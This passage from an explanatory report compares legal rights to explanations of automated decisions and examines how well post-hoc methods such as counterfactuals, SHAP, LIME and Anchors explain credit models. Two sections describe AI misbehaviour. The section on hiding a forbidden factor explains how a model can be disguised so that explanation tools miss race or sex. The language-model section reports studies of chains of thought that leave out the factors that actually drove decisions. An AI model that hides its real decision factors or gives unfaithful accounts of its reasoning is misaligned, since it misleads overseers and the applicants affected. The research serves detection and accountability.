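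This is a sensible compromise because somebody independent sees the weight even if the customer never does. But it helps only people who are prepared to bring a complaint or a lawsuit after the company has refused. The Austrian customer's dispute was over a contract that cost €10 a month, and it took a favourable judgment, a further proceeding to enforce it and a ruling from Luxembourg.

### What the AI Act adds

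Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not solely automated. According to *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person has this right when a deployer has made a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

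The system must also be of a kind listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. It also includes critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes that category.

The deployer, here the bank, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer receives an applicant's score and makes the actual decision, the GDPR might not entitle the applicant to an explanation, but under Article 86 of the AI Act she could ask what the officer did with the score. AlgoSoc also gives the example of systems used in managing workers, education or law enforcement that do not rely on personal data, which the GDPR does not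 cover.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but no right to contest the decision. A person who learns that a decision was wrong has to rely on the GDPR, employment law, administrative law or other law to appeal it. The right to an explanation also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

Providers can themselves exempt a listed system from the Act's high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use this exemption to avoid giving explanations. The danger is smaller for credit scores, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

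The Act's definition of an AI system leaves another gap, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a similar scheme in Europe would almost certainly fall outside Article 86, however much harm it did. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

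The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general application date. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new Article 113 postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements, and the main duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

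Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the amendment did not change the general application date, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has therefore probably applied since 2 August 2026.

The right in Article 86 probably applies before December 2027, but a bank could argue that it doesn't. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the provision that makes a listed system high-risk, is postponed until then. Against this, Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, and legislators who wanted to delay an individual right could have added it to the list of postponed provisions. Only a court ruling would remove the doubt.

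Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the amendment lets companies put further units of the same model on the market without additional obligations if the design stays the same. A bank that has used the same scoring model since 2025 could therefore argue that Article 86 does not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

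Even a person who clearly has the right may not know that she can use it. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in the part of Chapter III postponed until December 2027. Articles 12 to 14, on records, instructions and human oversight, are also postponed, though they should give deployers the material for an explanation. Until then, an applicant may have to guess that a bank used AI, and the bank may know little about its own system. The Act's main list of fines does not include Article 86, so penalties depend largely on national law.

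### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

A separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. As the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, the bill would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also make the contract exception easier to use by specifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

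A human can assess almost any loan application, so on a strict reading a bank could rarely show that it needs to leave the decision to software. The Commission's second change would remove that obstacle. The applicant would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal, but more banks could leave the initial decision to software, and she would have to use those rights to get a person involved.

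EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised a plan to allow access requests only for data protection purposes. If someone asked for an explanation to prepare a lawsuit, a company might then object that her purpose is litigation.

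National governments have resisted some of this in the Council of the EU. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would let a company refuse an access request as abusive if it can show that the person has an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. This is much narrower than a general test of purpose, and it should pose little risk to an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down.

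EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the Council's first compromise had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22, which covers automated decisions. By May the Council was again working with a rewritten article, according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The May draft restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the clarification about contracts into the preamble. It also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to specify criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, regards this as a loss of legal certainty. The loan applicant would be better off than under the Commission's text, because the prohibition would remain in the article itself.

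EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In June, the Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). As of December 2026, the original Article 22 is still the law.

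### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

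A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The applicant therefore does not have to prove that the decision was automated, which is often the hardest part of a claim under Article 22. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that lenders cannot excuse themselves by saying their model is too complex to yield specific reasons. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on that advice.

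The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A lender may write "length of residence" without telling the loan applicant that two years was too short or that three more would have been enough.

She would also have no right to make the lender reconsider. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can dispute its accuracy. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate. This helps the applicant whose file contains another customer's debt, if the error came from the agency, but she may have to apply again even after a correction. It does not help the applicant who was in hospital, because her report is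 accurate.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions that govern it.

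A business will have to notify people before it uses the technology. On request, it must explain the logic in a way that shows how the system processed the person's information, and tell them the outcome and how it used the system's output. It may withhold trade secrets. California's regulator has adopted a demanding test of human involvement, under which the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

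People can generally opt out of the technology, but a business need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business can therefore choose to offer only an appeal, which, unlike an opt-out, helps people only after a mistake has happened. Other exceptions to the opt-out cover some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work. The loan applicant may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law. The California law also doesn't apply to public agencies.

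Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, give reasons and offer an appeal. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, so an employee's involvement does not by itself exempt a company.

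After an adverse decision, a Colorado company will have 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a meaningful human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. That qualification lets companies avoid reviews when they are expensive, which is likely when there are many cases to review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

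### Britain and South Korea

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK version of Article 22. Its replacement, Articles 22A to 22D, has applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any lawful basis, though the old restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

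In exchange, the safeguards apply more widely. The organisation must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, whether it relied on a contract, consent or a statute. A British benefits claimant may therefore have clearer rights on paper than a claimant in an EU country whose legislature has chosen weaker safeguards. British courts can take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them. Ministers can change some of the details through regulations.

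South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, puts special duties on businesses that provide "high-impact" AI. This category includes loan screening, recruitment, medical devices, transport, energy and nuclear facilities. The businesses must prepare to explain a system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train it, as far as this is technically possible. None of the other laws limits the explanation in this way, and the limit favours the companies whose models are hardest to understand.

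South Korea's AI Basic Act does not give individuals a right to appeal. They have to use the Personal Information Protection Act, which since March 2024 has let them ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, or refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. If someone refuses a decision, the organisation must normally set it aside or have a human reconsider it. The science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act and has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

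The table compares these laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law and status | Trigger | Explanation owed | Appeal owed | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22: in force, amendments pending | Solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score that largely determines the outcome | Which personal data the system used, and how | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and contestation; if a statute authorises the decision, whatever safeguards it contains | Data protection authorities and courts |
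| AI Act, Article 86: probably applicable since 2 August 2026 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | National authorities and courts |
| US credit laws: in force | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | None against the lender; a right to dispute errors in a credit report | Federal regulators and courts |
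| California's rules: in force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Significant decision with no real human involvement | The logic, the outcome and how the business used the output | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: duties begin 1 January 2027 | Adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | The decision and the technology's role | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
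| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: in force since 5 February 2026 | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and contestation | Data protection regulator and courts |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in force, with a grace period for fines | Use of high-impact AI | Result, main criteria and training data, as far as technically possible | None | Science ministry |
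| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act: in force | Completely automated decision | An explanation on request | Refusal of the decision or human reconsideration, if the effects are significant | Privacy commission |

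## How is a complex model's decision explained, and can the explanation be trusted?

European law makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A commercial credit model may combine hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network, and nobody can find the reason for a refusal by reading the model. Companies therefore use post-hoc explanation methods. Many of these feed the model altered versions of the applicant's file and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

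The short points formula from the loan example is a good test for these methods, because anyone can check their results against it.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. A search program starts from a rejected applicant's file and looks for a similar file that the model would approve. The difference between the two files is the explanation, and the company can produce it without disclosing the model's formula.

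The refused applicant has 5 points and needs 8. The program could report any of the three changes from the loan example: no missed payment, an income of €45,000, or five years at her address. It could also report a combination, such as an income of €40,000 and three years at the address, which would have given her 8 − 3 + 3 = 8 points.

Someone must choose which of these changes to tell her about. The usual rule is to report the smallest, but euros, payments and years have no common unit. If a programmer treats €10,000, one missed payment and one year as equal steps, the three changes measure 1.5, 1 and 3 steps, and the program reports the missed payment. Another programmer might divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, say €20,000, half a payment and five years. The changes then measure 0.75, 2 and 0.6, and the program reports the address. Neither programmer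 is wrong, and Huang and Grote doubt that a sensible general definition of the smallest change exists.

If the bank mentions only the address, the applicant may never discover that her file contains another customer's debt. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" for the practice of picking whichever true counterfactuals suit the decision-maker. The selection can also be accidental, because most search programs, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, return a close counterfactual without establishing that it is the closest.

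The great advantage of counterfactuals is that an auditor can easily verify each one by running the altered file through the model and seeing whether it is approved.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution methods try to show how much each fact counted in a decision, which a counterfactual does not do. They give every feature a number. The best-known family is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. In a credit decision, the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the score of an average applicant.

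The calculation starts with the baseline file, replaces its entries one by one with the applicant's, and records how the score changes each time. The change may depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages each entry's change over every possible order.

Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for four years. That person scores 12 points, 7 more than our applicant. The bank's formula counts each feature separately, so the order makes no difference, and a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two files. Income contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, the missed payment −3 × (1 − 0) = −3, and the address 1 × (2 − 4) = −2. Together they account for the 7-point difference.

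The order in which features are replaced matters once they interact. For example, the bank might deduct 2 further points from anyone who has missed a payment and has lived at their address for less than three years. The applicant would then have 3 points, 9 fewer than the average applicant. Replacing the payment record first lowers the score by 3 points, and replacing the address then lowers it by 4. In the opposite order, the address lowers it by 2 and the payment record by 5. On average, the payment record contributes −4 and the address −3, so each takes half of the extra penalty. Income still contributes −2.

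An exact calculation has to score every combination of old and new entries. Three features give 8 combinations, but 30 give more than a billion. Programs therefore either sample combinations at random, as KernelSHAP does, or use the structure of decision trees, as TreeSHAP does.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone it barely approved, who earns €35,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for one year. That person has exactly 8 points.

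| Feature | The applicant | Contribution against the average applicant (12 points) | Contribution against a barely approved applicant (8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | −2 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years at address | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 5 points | −7 | −3 |

Her two years at the address count against her in one comparison and in her favour in the other, even though the formula and her file are the same. There are many barely approved applicants to choose from, even if such a person may seem the natural comparison for someone who wants to know why she missed the threshold. Another might earn €20,000 and have lived at the same address for four years with no missed payments. Compared with that person, her income counts in her favour and her address counts against her.

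In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison group affects the main reason given for refusing credit. They trained a model on simulated credit records, for which they knew the true risk of default, and explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 people just on the approved side of the cut-off. Switching from a random 50 to the 50 who most resembled the applicant changed the main reason in 32% of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it in only about 7%.

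One simulated applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the late payment was by far the main reason. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, so heavy use of credit became the main reason.

This affects the letters that American lenders must send. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations of Regulation B describe two comparisons, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and one with all applicants. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore refuse our applicant and lawfully give different reasons, with only one lender mentioning her length of residence.

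### LIME and Anchors

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, describes how a model behaves close to one case. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, giving more importance to the copies most like the original, and reports the sum's weights as the explanation.

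LIME would recover the bank's formula of 2 points for each €10,000 of income, −3 for each missed payment and 1 for each year. With a more complicated model, the weights depend on how much the copies differ from the original. If the bank stopped adding points for income above €50,000, LIME would still give the full 2 points per €10,000 when all the copies had incomes below that level, but a smaller weight when their incomes ranged above and below it.

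LIME weights and Shapley values measure different things. In this example, LIME gives the address a weight of +1 because another year there would help the applicant. The address has a Shapley value of −2 against the average applicant because she has lived there for less time than average. Someone who reads both numbers as "the effect of the address" will wrongly conclude that they contradict each other.

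The same three researchers later developed Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same. For example, the bank will refuse anyone with a missed payment, an income of at most €35,000 and no more than three years at their address, because such a person cannot get more than 7 points. Our applicant would learn from this that she would still be refused after a raise of €5,000 and another year at her address.

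### Different reasons for the same decision

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor towards the refusal and another counted it as a factor against the refusal.

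The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether an American defendant will reoffend. On this dataset, the methods had only seven features to rank, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in broadly opposite orders in some cases. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

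Studies from 2026 show that explanation methods still disagree. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a credit model in which being young raised the score according to both LIME and TreeSHAP, but KernelSHAP did not fully confirm this. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both versions of SHAP, so agreeing on a family of methods would not be enough to prevent disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that even a single method can give varying results, because KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples and running either again on an unchanged file shifts the numbers. Larger samples reduce this variation, but they do not make different methods agree.

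Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things, as LIME and SHAP do with the applicant's address. But she receives only one letter and cannot tell whether another method would have put a different reason first. *XALIGN* recommends drawing firm conclusions only where the methods agree and presenting the rest as uncertain. In its example, they agreed on the length of the loan, the amount borrowed, low savings and the lack of a checking account. The same rule would be sensible for refusal letters, although it might leave some applicants with very few reasons.

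Two models can also reach the same decision in different ways. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, the models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was much lower between a tree-based model and a linear one than between two tree-based models. Trees can learn that a missed payment matters more for someone who has just moved, whereas a linear formula must give it the same weight for everyone. Each explanation may be correct about its own model, so the reasons an applicant receives depend partly on which model the bank bought.

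### What an attribution leaves open

Even a perfectly calculated Shapley value can mislead someone who uses it to predict what the model would do with a slightly different file. Suppose a bank's model gives 5 points for an income of €30,000 and 7 points for €40,000. For an applicant who earns €30,000, income has a Shapley value of −2 against a baseline of €40,000. That value is the same whether the model gives 6 points for €35,000, in which case a raise to that income would help her, or, more unusually, only 4 points, in which case the raise would hurt her.

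*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties: the contributions add up to the gap from the baseline, and, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

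Suppose someone uses only these numbers to judge whether a higher income would raise the score. She might expect a benefit where there is none, or miss a real one. The theorem shows that, across all the models in a reasonably flexible class, no way of reading the numbers guarantees a better balance between these two mistakes than flipping a coin. The theorem does not apply to linear formulas such as the bank's, where the attributions reveal how the model behaves.

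Attribution methods might be reliable on real models even if they can't be guaranteed to work on every possible model. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simpler methods that measure the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was reliable on images.

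A contribution of −2 still accurately describes the gap from a particular baseline, but it is not advice. A contribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a lender considered her sex.

The researchers propose testing the model directly instead. To find out whether €5,000 more income would have helped, the bank can change the income in the file and run the model once. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose output could change only gradually, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. A computer can often do this quickly, but only someone with access to the model can run the test.

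### Hiding a forbidden factor

A dishonest company could hide how its model makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or, on a German credit dataset, purely by sex. They then disguised the models so that an inspector using LIME or SHAP would see an innocent explanation.

The trick exploits the altered files that both methods create. The methods change entries without regard for how they fit together in real life, so many of these files look unlike those of real people. The researchers trained a second model to recognise the artificial files. The system decided by race or sex when a file looked real, but used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. As a result, the explanation methods reported the harmless feature as the main one.

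The disguise worked best against LIME. The harmless feature ranked first in every test case on two datasets and in 91% of cases on the German one. Against SHAP, the attack moved the forbidden factor out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases. The rate fell to around 70% when the researchers used two harmless features instead of one. The models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the undisguised ones, while those built to fool SHAP matched 75% to 91% of the original decisions.

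Researchers have since looked for defences against such attacks, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. An inspector can also make a much simpler check by counting the real decisions, because the disguise changes only the explanation. A lender that decides purely by sex will approve one sex and refuse the other, which the count will reveal immediately. Subtler discrimination is harder to find in the totals, but the experiment gives regulators a good reason not to accept a company's explanations as proof that it is fair.

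### Should the bank use a model that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected cannot know whether hers is one of them. Slack and colleagues cite her further objection that these explanations report correlations and may not describe what the model computed.

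Interpretable models include scorecards like the bank's, small decision trees and short lists of rules. Rudin's best-known example is a list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

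People can also spot mistakes in a model they can read. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable set of rules learned from the data treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthmatic patients had done better, but only because the hospital gave them intensive care. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

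For tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files and medical records, the evidence is mixed but mostly supports Rudin against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies in 2019 and found that, in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning did no better on average than logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. But when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 credit-scoring methods on eight datasets in 2015, several were more accurate than logistic regression, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

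Newer interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap. A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so its score can rise steeply with income at first and then level off. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven such models against seven common alternatives on twenty datasets of this kind. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

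Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers, and can mean fewer wrongful refusals. Rudin suggested that organisations introducing a black box should at least have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This seems fair, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a test on the lender's own data, and a lender whose black box was no more accurate would have no good excuse for using it.

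Interpretable models have had much less success with raw images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. A company can also keep a simple formula secret, in which case an applicant learns no more than she would from a neural network.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A bank could also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide on the application. The model would write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This text may leave out what actually determined the decision, even though it looks like the explanation the applicant wants.

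In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, but this has not removed the problem. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

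In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the kinds of decision that explanation laws cover. They gave seven language models job applications, university applications and 2,500 artificial loan applications. Another language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions, and the researchers produced pairs of applications meant to differ in only one factor. They looked for factors that shifted decisions in a consistent direction but appeared as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

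They found such factors in all seven models. Five approved loans for women more often, usually by about two percentage points. The two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved applications written in a formal tone three to four points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but gave religion as a reason in only 12% of the decisions that changed.

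One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4's stated reason for rejecting one version was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. A refusal letter based on this reasoning would cite a real and relevant fact, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that anything else had affected the decision.

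The method performed fairly well when tested. It detected 85% of the biases that the researchers had instructed a model to apply but keep out of its reasoning, and it correctly left out every bias that the model stated openly. The rewritten applications may sometimes have differed in more than the intended factor, and some of the factors could be legitimate. All seven models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

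Most of the shifts were between two and six percentage points, so the great majority of decisions stayed the same. The written reasoning may well be a fair account in many of those cases, but nobody can tell from the text which ones. Arcuschin and colleagues mention evidence that models need to write out their reasoning to solve sufficiently complex problems, which makes the text more useful for monitoring. A short loan application is probably not that complex, and its tone can affect a model's decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

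### Looking inside the model

Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study the calculations inside a neural network. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas and then trace how these patterns affect one another. To test whether a pattern matters, they can suppress or strengthen it and see whether the output changes.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation did not match this calculation. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

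The same kind of research can help explain decisions about people. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that language models screening job applications favoured some candidates by race and sex, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. When they located and neutralised the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, the differences usually fell below one percentage point. This is strong evidence that those patterns had influenced the decisions, and it does not depend on the models' written explanations.

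But Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for. A refused applicant usually wants to know what mattered in her case, which requires a much more complete account. Lindsey and colleagues said that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Also in March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that one popular technique for finding such patterns did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team decided to give the technique lower priority.

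Some researchers are instead trying to build language models that are easier to understand, much as Rudin recommends for simpler tasks. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero. For some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark with the right symbol, they could isolate a small group of connections that performed the task. However, these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and matching a quotation mark is much simpler than assessing a loan.

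## Does an explanation give a person grounds to overturn a decision?

An accurate explanation tells the applicant which facts lowered her score. To have the refusal reversed, she must also show that it was wrong, and "wrong" can mean more than one thing. Freiesleben and colleagues separate three decisions that are easy to confuse:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1, where y is 1 for someone who would in fact repay and 0 for someone who would not.
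- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment among people with her features and τ is the lowest chance the bank has chosen to accept.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of that chance and x̃ is her file as the bank has recorded it.

Suppose the bank requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 70 of every 100 people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing her is then epistemically correct. If she is one of the 70, the refusal is also normatively incorrect, but nobody can know that yet. If instead 90 of every 100 such people repay and the model estimates 60, the refusal is epistemically incorrect whether or not she would have repaid.

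"Normatively correct" here means correct by the bank's own principles, not morally right. Both standards hold the bank to its aim of lending to people who will repay, and the second also holds it to the risk it has chosen to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer such standards because most disputes never reach a court. The two sides negotiate instead, and a lender cannot easily dismiss an argument based on its own principles. Someone who thinks the bank should take more risks needs a different argument.

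### Why explanations show only that an error lies nearby

Lawyers and computer scientists have often hoped that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing its explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 1,000 German loan files. They trained a decision tree without limiting its size, which makes odd results likely, and looked for the refused applicant who was closest to approval. The tree refused this person a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382.

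Two nearly identical applications should get the same answer, and asking for more money should not help, so one of the tree's two decisions is clearly wrong. But it may be the approval at 1,382. In that case the refusal was right, and the applicant has learned only that the tree would approve someone else who should be refused.

LIME, which estimates how each feature affects the score close to one case, gives even weaker evidence. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of repayment at an income of €30,000 and 58% at €31,000, when the true figures are 60% and 62%. LIME would show a higher income counting against the applicant, which is absurd. But if approval requires an 80% chance of repayment, refusal is still correct at both incomes.

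Anchors has the same problem. It found that a missed payment, an income of at most €35,000 and no more than three years at the address were together sufficient for a refusal. The applicant may think that someone who earns €35,000 and has lived at their address for three years deserves a loan despite one missed payment. If she is right, the bank is misjudging such people, but she earns less and moved in more recently, so this doesn't show that the bank misjudged her.

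In all three cases, common sense may be mistaken. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, for example, so it could be reasonable for a model to treat them as less reliable. Even when common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case, and most models make some mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a person might establish in four levels, strongest first.

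| Level | What the person has shown | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Incorrect feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar file | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
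| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar file | A LIME weight that conflicts with common sense |

### An entry that is false

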